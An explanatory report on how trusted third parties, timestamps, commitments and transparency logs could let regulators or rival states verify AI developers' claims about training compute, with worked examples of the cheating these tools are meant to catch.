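# Trusted third parties and independent anchors in verifying compute and training claims

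## Why is a developer's own record of a training run not enough?

Compute verification means checking from outside what an AI developer or a state claims about how much computing power it used, what it trained, and on which data. The prover owns the AI hardware and makes the claim, and the verifier wants the claim checked. The easiest case involves a company and its regulator, while the hardest involves two rival states, with the prover's companies working alongside its government. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the hardest case to nuclear arms control, where information about the other side is incomplete, sensitive and often deliberately obscured.

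An anchor is a source of evidence outside the prover's control that a verifier can check a claim against. Some anchors are trusted third parties, meaning organisations that both sides rely on to act honestly. Others are public lists that anyone can copy, or instruments such as a current probe on a power cable.

### Training runs and how to count them

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The parameters start out random. In a training run, the developer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of specialised chips, which usually takes two to four months for frontier models, and saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints,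 along the way. Inference is the later use of the finished model to answer requests, which does not change the parameters.

The usual measure of all this work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. There are two common ways to count. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out both in a study that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips really achieved. The parameter method uses the model itself:

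C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to run the token forward through the model and about four to work backward to find the corrections.

Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters. The short formula puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. In practice, language-model training uses between 20% and 60% of the chips' peak speed. At 40%, that cluster would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

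### What a state might have to prove

Verifiers focus on compute because it is physical. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little trace, while large clusters of chips take up buildings and draw power. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, lists many properties that outsiders might check, including the number and location of chips, the training data and the safety procedures the developer followed.

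The simplest claim is that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations. Even this claim requires the parties to agree on which compute counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic training data, but a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

A state under a training limit would still want to run models for its hospitals and businesses, so it might instead claim that its chips did inference and not training. The two have become harder to tell apart, because in some newer training methods the model generates many answers and then learns from them. Much of the work in such a training run looks like inference.

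Claims about data and procedure involve more detail about the run. A developer might want to show that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset using a particular recipe, with nothing dangerous mixed in. Other claims are negative. Harack gives the examples of a state showing that its civilian computers do no military work, or that it is not building a superintelligence. Evidence about one run can support a positive claim, but a negative claim needs evidence about everything else the prover's machines did, and some assurance that the prover has no undeclared chips elsewhere.

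How detailed the evidence must be is disputed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between hostile states, argues that totals and training-to-inference ratios are too coarse to stop covert development, and asks for evidence that identifies every forward pass. The draft invites readers to object that this is too much to ask.

### Compute rules rest on self-reporting

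Existing law requires much less. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 16,384-chip cluster above would exceed that threshold in under 18 days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to the guidelines, compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but the Commission chose it because it combines model size and data size into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

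Providers estimate their own training compute. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. It may use either counting method if it records the method and stays within a 30% margin of error, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). On request, it must also provide documentation of compute, training time and energy use.

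Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But evaluating a finished model shows what it can do and gives only indirect evidence of what went into it. Outsiders have even less to examine if the model never leaves the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still fall under the Act, but the Commission would still need a way to learn that one exists.

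The threshold has not changed, though many people have wanted it to. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because the present figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would overwhelm the evaluators. The news service MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany had also pressed for a higher figure, as the Commission prepared to brief member states on an update. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The EU did amend the Act that summer, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amended Article 51 keeps 10^25. The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the statute.

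A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports but would not make them more credible. To check the reports, Erben and colleagues suggest that providers give both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate of compute. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. The regulator could calculate a third estimate from energy consumption. Cloud companies' billing and performance data give an upper limit on the size of a customer's run, although a developer can split a run among several clouds or own its data centre, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A model that scores far better than its declared compute would suggest should be examined more closely. They also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, to find undeclared runs, identity checks on large cloud customers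 and a map of large clusters.

The paper acknowledges that comparing estimates "would not allow for detection of fraudulent reporting". It says a direct check would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

A developer that controls its own records can make separate compute estimates agree on a false total. Suppose a developer has done a run the size of Llama 3.1's, 67 days on 16,384 chips, and wants to appear to have stayed below 10^25 FLOP. It reports 15 days instead of 67, and 3.5 trillion tokens instead of about 15.6 trillion. The hardware and parameter methods then both give 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a closer match than an honest developer would usually get, because the same party chose both sets of inputs. The developer would also have to understate its energy use. An independent anchor, such as a reading from the grid operator's meter, would make this deception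 much harder.

### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

One response is to demand records that nobody can alter without being detected. Nearly every verification proposal uses cryptographic tools to make such records.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash is quick to compute, but no one knows a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing.

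A hash can serve as a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. Suppose a developer hashes its training log in March and gives the verifier only the 64-character hash. If the developer hands over the log in September, the verifier can hash it again, and a single altered digit will give a different result. When the committed item is just a token count, the verifier could find it by hashing every plausible count until one matches. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the count before hashing and reveals both later.

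Commitments suit rivals because they let a developer keep its training logs, which contain business secrets and sometimes state secrets. The low-trust draft describes a system in which the prover gives the verifier signed hashes and keeps the underlying data. The verifier can later demand that the prover enter a random part of that data into a secure environment for checking.

A Merkle tree does the same job for many records at once. Suppose a developer has four daily logs, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, then C's and D's, and finally hashes those two results into a single value, the Merkle root. To show later that log C belonged to the set, the developer hands over C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the one it already holds, without seeing the contents of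 the other three logs. With a million records, the proof for any one of them needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

To sign a record digitally, a developer uses a private key that it keeps secret, and it publishes a matching public key. Suppose it signs the line "run 7, finished 3 March" along with the Merkle root. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those characters, and the check fails if somebody changes the 3 to a 4. The developer cannot plausibly disown the statement afterwards unless it can argue that someone stole the key. But the signature doesn't prove that the run finished on 3 March, because the developer could have typed any date before signing.

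### A valid record of a run that never happened

Hashing and signing a training record does not tie it to what the chips actually did. Suppose a prover used a cluster to train a model that a treaty forbids, but wants its rival to believe that the cluster spent the spring training a harmless translation model. The prover writes logs for the translation model. A convincing error curve is easy to fake, because a model's error falls along a smooth and well-studied curve during training. The prover adds a few hardware failures for realism and labels some large files of numbers as checkpoints. It then hashes everything, builds the tree and signs the root.

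The verifier now asks for the log of 14 April and receives it, with a correct Merkle proof and a valid signature. It could ask for the logs of all the other days and get the same result. Each check only compares parts of the record with each other, and the prover wrote the whole record.

A more demanding verifier could rerun a stretch of the declared training to check that one checkpoint leads to the next, which would expose invented numbers. But the prover can pass this check by training the translation model for real and misreporting the circumstances. It might have done the run a year earlier or on other machines. Or it might use the declared cluster but understate the chips' utilisation. If the chips achieve 60% of peak speed and the prover declares 20%, both of which are normal for the industry, two thirds of the cluster's work can go to the forbidden model.

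### Five jobs for an anchor

Each of these tricks relies on a freedom the prover has because it alone made the record. An anchor is useful to the extent that it removes one of those freedoms, and anchors can do five such jobs.

A developer can write its own record of a training run afterwards, when it already knows what the inspectors are asking about, and put any date on it. An independent anchor can prevent this backdating. If an outside service received a hash of the record in March, the developer must have written the record by then, although the record could still be false.

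An anchor can hold a developer to one version of its record. A signature alone can't do this, because a developer can sign two different roots. It could tell investors that a run used 3.8 × 10^25 operations and tell a treaty inspectorate that it used 8.5 × 10^24, and each audience would find no fault in its own copy. Cryptographers call this equivocation. A public list that everyone reads, and that outsiders monitor for deletions, makes equivocation hard to sustain.

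An anchor can identify the device. The invented translation run used no machine at all, and the year-old run used the wrong one. If each chip holds its own secret key and signs statements about itself, a verifier can link a record to particular chips and count them. The verifier then has to trust whoever made the chips and installed the keys.

An anchor can supply a challenge that the prover cannot predict. A prover that knows which days the verifier will examine needs to be honest only about those days. The verifier should therefore choose the days after the prover has committed to its records, using a source that the prover can neither predict nor influence. A fresh challenge can also require a chip to do new work on the spot, so that the prover cannot answer with an old recording.

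Finally, an anchor can observe the physical machine. Sensors can measure power draw and network traffic even if the prover records nothing, so they can catch understated utilisation that careful replay would miss. This is the only one of the five jobs that directly addresses work missing from the record, but it is limited to buildings with sensors.

The first two jobs constrain the record but don't establish whether it describes anything real. The other three connect it to hardware, but they are much more demanding for the prover, which has to let keys trusted by a foreign party, or that party's questions or instruments, near its most valuable machines.

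### How much cheating must the verifier be able to catch?

The low-trust draft assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies, and that it has the best hackers in the world. It assumes that the verifier is the same kind of alliance and would like to use the inspections to steal the prover's models and code. Building a system that makes every violation impossible for such a prover seems infeasible.

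The draft's way around this is the covert adversary, a model it takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell in "Security Against Covert Adversaries". A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. As the draft puts the condition, cheating stops paying when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If a state gains 10 units from a secret training run and would lose 100 if exposed, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. The verifier can miss most individual violations and still deter cheating, because a prover that cheats repeatedly has to evade every layer of checking each time.

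The condition depends as much on the penalty as on the anchors. With a 10% chance of detection, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is an expected loss of 0.3% of turnover, which a company might willingly pay for a lead at the frontier. Losing the European market is probably the more serious threat. Between states there is no fine, and the penalty for being caught is whatever the other side can credibly do in response. The model also fits badly if a state thinks the prize is decisive, or no longer minds being seen to break the agreement. Anchors would not deter such a state, though they might give its rivals some warning.

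The draft describes two further difficulties. First, an attacker can build a replica of the verification system and practise on it in private, so even the first real attempt may be well rehearsed. Second, a mismatched hash may result from cheating, but also from a cosmic ray flipping a bit or a fault in the checking software. Detection deters much less if a prover can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft therefore recommends that the parties test the system for its typical false alarms before they rely on it, and agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

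## What can a timestamp prove about a training run?

The easiest use of an anchor is to stop a prover from backdating its records, and commercial services already do this. A timestamp authority receives the hash of a file, adds the time and signs the two together. Anyone with the file and the signed statement can later check that the file existed by the stamped time.

### A request under RFC 3161

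*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defined a common form for this exchange, the internet standard RFC 3161. Suppose a developer wants to stamp its training log for 3 March.

1. The developer hashes the log with SHA-256 on its own machine, so the log itself stays private.
2. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce, which is a large random number that it uses only once.
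3. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, reads its clock and returns a token. The token contains the hash, the time, a serial number and the same nonce, and the authority signs it with a key that it uses only for timestamps. The developer checks all of this. If the nonce matches, nobody has answered the request with an old token.
4. In September the developer gives the verifier the log and the token. The verifier hashes the log, compares the result with the hash in the token and checks the signature. It also checks whether the authority has reported the signing key as stolen.

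The standard bars the authority from examining the hash, except to check its length, and from naming the requester in the token. The authority therefore learns almost nothing about the run.

The token is reliable only if the authority is honest and keeps its signing key secure. A thief with the key can sign tokens for any past date, so a theft casts doubt on every token signed with it. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of all its tokens, or that the developer get a second token from another authority. A second token also helps if one authority lies, provided the developer doesn't control both authorities.

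### Chains, newspapers and blockchains

A decade before the standard, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to make false dates infeasible even for a dishonest service. In their linking scheme, each certificate includes data from the one before. In reply to request number n, the service signs

C(n) = (n, time, client, hash, L(n))

where L(n) contains the time, client and hash from request n − 1, plus a hash of L(n − 1). The service also tells each client who made the next request.

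To backdate a client's file to 3 March, the service would have to include the file's hash in the certificates it issued just after that date, but other clients already hold those certificates. The service can't issue a certificate dated next week either, because it would need hashes that clients have not yet sent. Its only option is to invent a chain of false certificates long enough to exhaust anyone who goes from client to client checking. The scheme therefore needs a steady flow of unrelated customers who keep their certificates.

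If a time-stamping service publishes its hashes, a verifier can check a timestamp without asking the service's customers. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed collecting many requests in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper, which libraries then keep on microfilm (*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, 1992). The company Surety has run such a service since 1995 and prints its hashes in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). A forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in many libraries. But the service can still refuse a customer, and the dates are only as precise as the printing schedule.

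Bitcoin replaces both the service and the newspaper. Computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public chain, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. Winning takes an enormous number of hash computations, so anyone rewriting an old block has to redo the work for that block and all later ones, faster than the other miners extend the chain. A developer can put a Merkle root in a transaction, and the block that includes the transaction supplies the date. Because the winner changes from block to block, no single miner can keep the transaction out for long. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade.

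Bitcoin's timestamps are imprecise, however, because a miner can date a block up to two hours ahead of the clocks on other computers in the network. A verifier that keeps its own copy of the chain can date blocks more precisely by recording when each one arrived.

### Dating a record from both sides

Whichever method the developer chooses, the timestamp shows that the file existed by a certain date. The developer may have written it years earlier, so Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp only as evidence against backdating. The file's contents may also be false. For example, the logs of the invented translation run could all carry valid timestamps.

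Bayer and colleagues explain that to show a file is no older than a certain moment, its author must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. This could be the hash of the newest Bitcoin block or a value from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The US standards institute NIST runs a beacon that publishes every minute, but a rival might suspect that the US government can learn its values early. The verifier can avoid this problem by sending its own random number, although a public value is more useful for convincing third parties.

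A developer can combine both kinds of evidence in a 90-day run. Each hour, it starts a new log with the latest random value and the hash of the previous log, then timestamps the log at the end of the hour. This produces 90 × 24 = 2,160 logs, whose hashes take up less than 70 kilobytes in total. If the run began at midnight, log number 1,000 starts with the random value from 15:00 on day 42 and has a timestamp from 16:00 that day, so the developer must have put the log together within that hour.

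Regular stamping works best when the reason to tamper appears after the records are stamped. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a company that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. By the time it learns which ones are incriminating, it can no longer change them. But a developer that planned its deception before the run can write 2,160 false logs in advance and paste in each random value as it comes out.

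That trick works because the random value doesn't affect the data beside it. Haber and Stornetta point out that a stamp can establish both the earliest and latest times a document could have been created only if stamping is part of creating it. In training, the random value could set the order of the next hour's data. A different order produces different parameters, so a checkpoint from last year's run would not match the verifier's rerun of that hour.

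### Specification first, challenge last

The verifier also needs to know whether the developer wrote the specification before training. A developer that wrote it afterward could present whatever it had done as its plan. For example, a promise to leave out dangerous biology texts means little if the developer defines "dangerous" after it knows which texts it used.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, build this order into their design. Before training, the developer publishes

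commitment = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(starting parameters) )

where H is a hash function, "root" means a Merkle root and ‖ means joining the values end to end. The developer can also commit to limits at this stage, such as a maximum number of operations. During training it adds hashes from every step to a chain. The auditor signs the end of the chain before anyone opens the random seed that determines which parts it will check, so the developer can't adjust its records to fit the questions. On its own, they write, the first commitment is "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work".

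The order greatly affects the chance of catching false logs. Suppose the developer has falsified 216 of its 2,160 hourly logs in ways that a close check would reveal, and the verifier checks 20 logs at random. The chance that it misses every false one is about 0.9^20, or 12%. If the developer knows the 20 hours in advance, it can keep those logs accurate, which raises the chance to 100%.

Clock times are sometimes too coarse to show which event came first. Under RFC 3161, if an authority's clock is accurate to one second, the verifier can order two tokens only when their times differ by more than two seconds, unless the authority guarantees the order. A developer can avoid this problem by putting the earlier file's hash inside the later file, which shows that the developer had the earlier file first.

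### One run, many records

None of this stops a developer from keeping several records of the same run. It could write eight versions of each hourly log, each with a different compute total, and timestamp them all. Every version would contain the right random values and dates. In September, when the developer has some idea of what the verifier knows, it could hand over the version that fits and delete the others.

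The timestamping authority wouldn't notice if a developer stamped many versions, because it doesn't examine the hashes. Counting the stamps wouldn't help either, since one stamp on a Merkle root can cover thousands of versions. A developer could do the same with a single Bitcoin transaction.

The parties can prevent this by agreeing beforehand that only one sequence of entries counts. The developer registers the run and a public key before training starts, then submits exactly one signed entry each hour. Each entry contains a number and the hash of the previous entry, in a fixed format that leaves no room for alternatives. The verifier ignores stamped records outside the sequence and asks for an explanation if a number is missing or repeated. The registry has to check the developer's signature itself, because RFC 3161 tokens don't identify the requester. Haber and Stornetta describe the paper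 equivalent, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages and none left blank.

The developer can still enter a false log, but it has to settle on one version every hour, before it knows what the verifier will ask. All inspectors also have to see the same sequence, which requires a public append-only log. A registered sequence for one run gives no information about a second run the developer never registered.

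### Renewing old stamps

A single sequence works only if each hash matches only one file. If a developer can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same hash, it can timestamp one and later show either, so it can again keep several records. RFC 3161 uses SHA-1 and MD5 as examples in its request format, and researchers have since produced collisions for both.

A forger needs a file that both matches the timestamped hash and makes sense. Haber and Stornetta expected this to give some protection, because random bytes almost never form English text. Checkpoints have less of this protection because their parameters already look like noise.

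When a hash function fails, every stamp that relies on it becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing the stamps under a stronger scheme before that happens, but the method in their 1991 paper was wrong, and Bayer and colleagues corrected it the next year. The developer must stamp the file and the old certificate together. The new stamp covers the file itself with a stronger hash, and dates from a time when nobody could forge the old certificate. Stamping the old certificate alone isn't enough, because it contains only the old hash, and a forger who finds another file with that hash can attach it to the renewed certificate.

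Renewal also protects a token if its original signature fails. If the developer renews a 2026 token in 2030, someone who steals the original signing key in 2031 can't undermine it. Adams and colleagues recommend renewal in any case, because every signing key has a limited life.

Renewing timestamps on training records is a lot of work, since the developer has to keep the original files and hash them all again. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes, so 2,160 hourly checkpoints would come to about 1.75 million gigabytes. A verifier that holds only hashes can't renew the timestamps itself. An agreement would have to require renewal, or a developer could let an awkward record lapse.

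### Have AI systems broken these schemes?

AI systems made progress at codebreaking in 2026, but the published attacks have not broken SHA-256. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it from the US standards process, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

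The hash functions were weakened less. Anthropic reports that attacks on SHA-1, which was already unsafe, and on Poseidon improved less than tenfold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Poseidon for the developer's commitments but designed the system so that a similar hash function could replace it.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, doubts that language models threaten symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions and ciphers such as AES. He finds it significant that Mythos attacked only a weakened form of AES and found nothing against the full cipher. But less studied designs are at risk. In a benchmark described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five frontier models each broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes with no known practical break. Most of the benchmark's schemes came from standards competitions.

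Signatures are the greater worry. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the two companies announced on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. The report does not name the affected schemes. Most timestamp authorities sign with RSA or elliptic-curve keys, which rely on problems of this general kind, so renewing their tokens early would be prudent. Hash chains published in newspapers don't need signatures to fix a date, and forged signatures would not let anyone rewrite old Bitcoin blocks.

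A verifier also can't count on learning in time that a hash function or signature scheme has been broken. The prover may own the world's best codebreaking model, and could use it to find a weakness and keep that weakness secret. The verifier can reduce this risk by requiring every record to be hashed with two functions of unrelated design, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, and by choosing timestamp authorities that sign with a scheme built only from hash functions.

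## Can a public log stop a developer from telling different inspectors different things?

Suppose a developer answers to two inspectorates. One enforces a limit of 10^25 operations per training run, and the other tracks AI chips and how each one is used. The developer has used a 16,384-chip cluster for 67 days. It tells the compute inspectorate that the run took 8.5 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. It tells the chip inspectorate that the run took 3.8 × 10^25, so that no chip time looks unexplained. Both records have valid signatures and timestamps, and confidentiality rules stop the inspectorates from comparing copies.

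Inspectorates could catch a developer that gave them different records by comparing hashes. Two copies of the same record have the same 64-character Merkle root, and reading out a root reveals nothing about the run. A transparency log, which is a public list that grows only at the end, makes this comparison routine. Every reader can check that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. The developer would submit its signed hourly entries to the log, and the inspectorates would accept only records that appear there.

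### How a transparency log works

The best-known public log design is the one for website certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out its second version in *RFC 9162* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

The log's operator hashes each entry to make a leaf of a Merkle tree, then hashes the leaves together in pairs until one root remains:

leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

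The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator then signs the root, the number of entries and the time. This signed tree head fixes the content and order of the whole log.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log, and it works like the Merkle proof for a single training log. Each hash in the proof doubles the number of entries covered, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 127.4 billion entries across the public certificate logs. If a single log held them all, a proof would need 37 hashes, or 1,184 bytes.

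A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Say the log has four entries on Monday, with root k, and seven on Friday. Friday's root is then H(1 ‖ k ‖ m), where m is a hash that covers the three new entries. The operator sends m to a reader who kept Monday's tree head. The reader hashes k and m together in the same way and compares the result with the root that the operator signed on Friday. If the operator had altered one of Monday's entries, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to k, and the comparison would fail. The proof is a little longer when the old size is not a power of two, but for a log of a million entries it contains at most 21 hashes.

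### Certificate Transparency

The web has used this design, called Certificate Transparency, for over a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the bank's public key. Browsers trust hundreds of authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. That attack led to Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

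Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each new certificate to several public logs. Each log operator returns a signed receipt, promising to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reject certificates without receipts from at least two logs. Site owners, or monitoring companies they hire, check the logs for certificates that nobody asked for. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but it can no longer keep it secret from the site's owner.

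Certificate Transparency has worked fairly well. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the case against Symantec, in which investigators found several rogue certificates in the logs. Browser makers have stopped trusting several certificate authorities because of what the logs revealed.

But a log entry helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs for up to 18 months before outsiders reported them. Cloudflare operates logs itself and runs a monitor that warns its customers about this problem, but the monitor did not send alerts for numeric addresses. The company also had too many certificates of its own to review them all by hand, and it misfiled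 the first two reports it received. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most of the software that connects to this service accepts unlogged certificates. That software would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

A log of training records would have the same two weaknesses. It would need paid staff to compare its entries with other evidence, and it would need a party that, like the browser, rejects anything unlogged. A regulator could keep unlogged models off the market, and a cloud company could refuse to start unregistered jobs. But a state that trains a secret model on its own chips needs neither the regulator's approval nor the cloud company's chips, so a log gives it little reason to register the run.

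### Most logs fail by accident

Log operators also make mistakes. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures since 2016, 16 of which ended the log. In six cases, an operator signed a receipt for a certificate but never added it to the log. In four cases, an operator signed tree heads that contradicted each other, as a cheating operator would. Ayer traces these four to mistakes: one operator also used a log's signing key for a test log, another made an error in a database recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to the storage of two real ones. He lists one security breach and no deliberate cheating, though the causes of four failures are unknown.

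A single flipped bit can ruin a log, as *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) shows. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log named Yeti 2022 and computed a root that differed from the signed one. Ayer narrowed the fault down to one entry, then flipped the bits of that entry's hash one at a time until the result fitted the tree. A cosmic ray or faulty hardware had probably changed the bit before the operator signed the root. The operator couldn't repair the log, because that would have meant either finding a different entry to match the wrong hash or signing a second root for the same number of entries.

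Browser makers respond by retiring the log, after which browsers give some weight to its old receipts but none to new ones. A certificate needs receipts from at least two logs that were in good standing when the authority issued it, but only one of those logs has to be in good standing today, so a single failure doesn't break any websites. When DigiCert (2020) shut down a log because attackers might have obtained its signing key, browser makers still retired it rather than rejecting it entirely. Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced the retirement of another log, which had errors that nobody could fix, in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's engineers run automatic checks on the logs in near real time and aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours.

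An accident of this kind would cause much more trouble between rivals. A website can get a new certificate in minutes, but a developer can't repeat a 67-day training run just because a bit flipped in the log. The obvious precaution is to send every training entry to several logs with separate operators, as browsers require for certificates. The parties would also have to agree in advance on how to tell an accident from deception, since either can produce two contradictory tree heads with valid signatures.

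### Two versions of one log

So far the log has moved the problem from the developer to the log's operator. The operator can keep two trees, one with the entry for 8.5 × 10^24 operations and one with the entry for 3.8 × 10^25, and show each inspectorate a different one. Both inspectorates receive correct inclusion proofs, as well as correct consistency proofs, because each tree only grows. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in the standard that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

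Monitors don't solve this on their own, because the operator can show a monitor a third tree. But a split is hard to maintain. Once the trees differ in one entry, every later root differs too, so the operator has to stop the inspectorates from ever comparing tree heads. If they compare them even once, they find either two roots for the same number of entries or two tree heads that no consistency proof can connect. The operator has signed both, so the inspectorates can prove the fraud to anyone.

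Browsers rarely make this comparison. They have no standard way to contact each other, and many sit behind home routers. None of the major browsers even asks for inclusion proofs, partly because each request would tell the log's operator which site the user is visiting. Google's partial remedy is to have some Chrome users, who opt in, send a random sample of their certificates and receipts to a Google server, which checks that the logs contain them. If a certificate has a chance p of being checked and an attacker uses n false ones, the chance of catching at least one is

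1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5% and 50 false certificates, that comes to 92%.

Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to work out who can be held responsible under each arrangement. Under plain Certificate Transparency, a dishonest log operator can hide a false certificate from an honest monitor, and nobody learns which authority issued it. Exchanging tree heads exposes the log's operator but not necessarily the authority, because the monitor still hasn't seen the hidden certificate. Chrome's method can expose both, because the monitor gets the certificate directly from the user, but only if the monitor is honest and knows which certificates are genuine.

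The two inspectorates could easily swap tree heads, which would reveal that someone had shown them different logs. To find out which compute total was false, they would also have to compare the log entries and then make the developer open the records behind them.

### Cosigners

The inspectorates may not communicate with each other, or one may have staff in a country where the prover controls the internet connection. Cosigning works without communication between them. A cosigner, or witness, is an independent party that keeps the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator sends a new tree head, the cosigner checks the consistency proof and signs only if the new tree extends the old one. The inspectorates ignore any tree head that lacks the cosignatures they require.

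Suppose both inspectorates require a signature from the same honest cosigner. The operator shows the cosigner the tree with the low compute total and gets a signature. The cosigner then won't sign the other tree, because no consistency proof links the two. The chip inspectorate either sees the low total or receives an unsigned tree head and rejects it. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) stresses this advantage over comparing tree heads afterwards, which can only detect a split once it has happened. If the inspectorates rely on different cosigners, the protection depends on how many signatures they require and how many cosigners are corrupt.

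*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that merges thousands of cosignatures into one of about 100 bytes. On a test network with simulated delays of 200 milliseconds, 8,000 cosigners signed a statement in about two seconds. Adding the system to a certificate log took a 315-line code change. An inspector can check the combined signature offline, so a prover gains little by controlling the local network.

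Actual witness networks are much smaller. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes one made up of 15 small devices that can cosign for almost any log. Volunteers around the world look after the devices, but one team operates the whole network, and Transparency.dev wants more independent operators to join.

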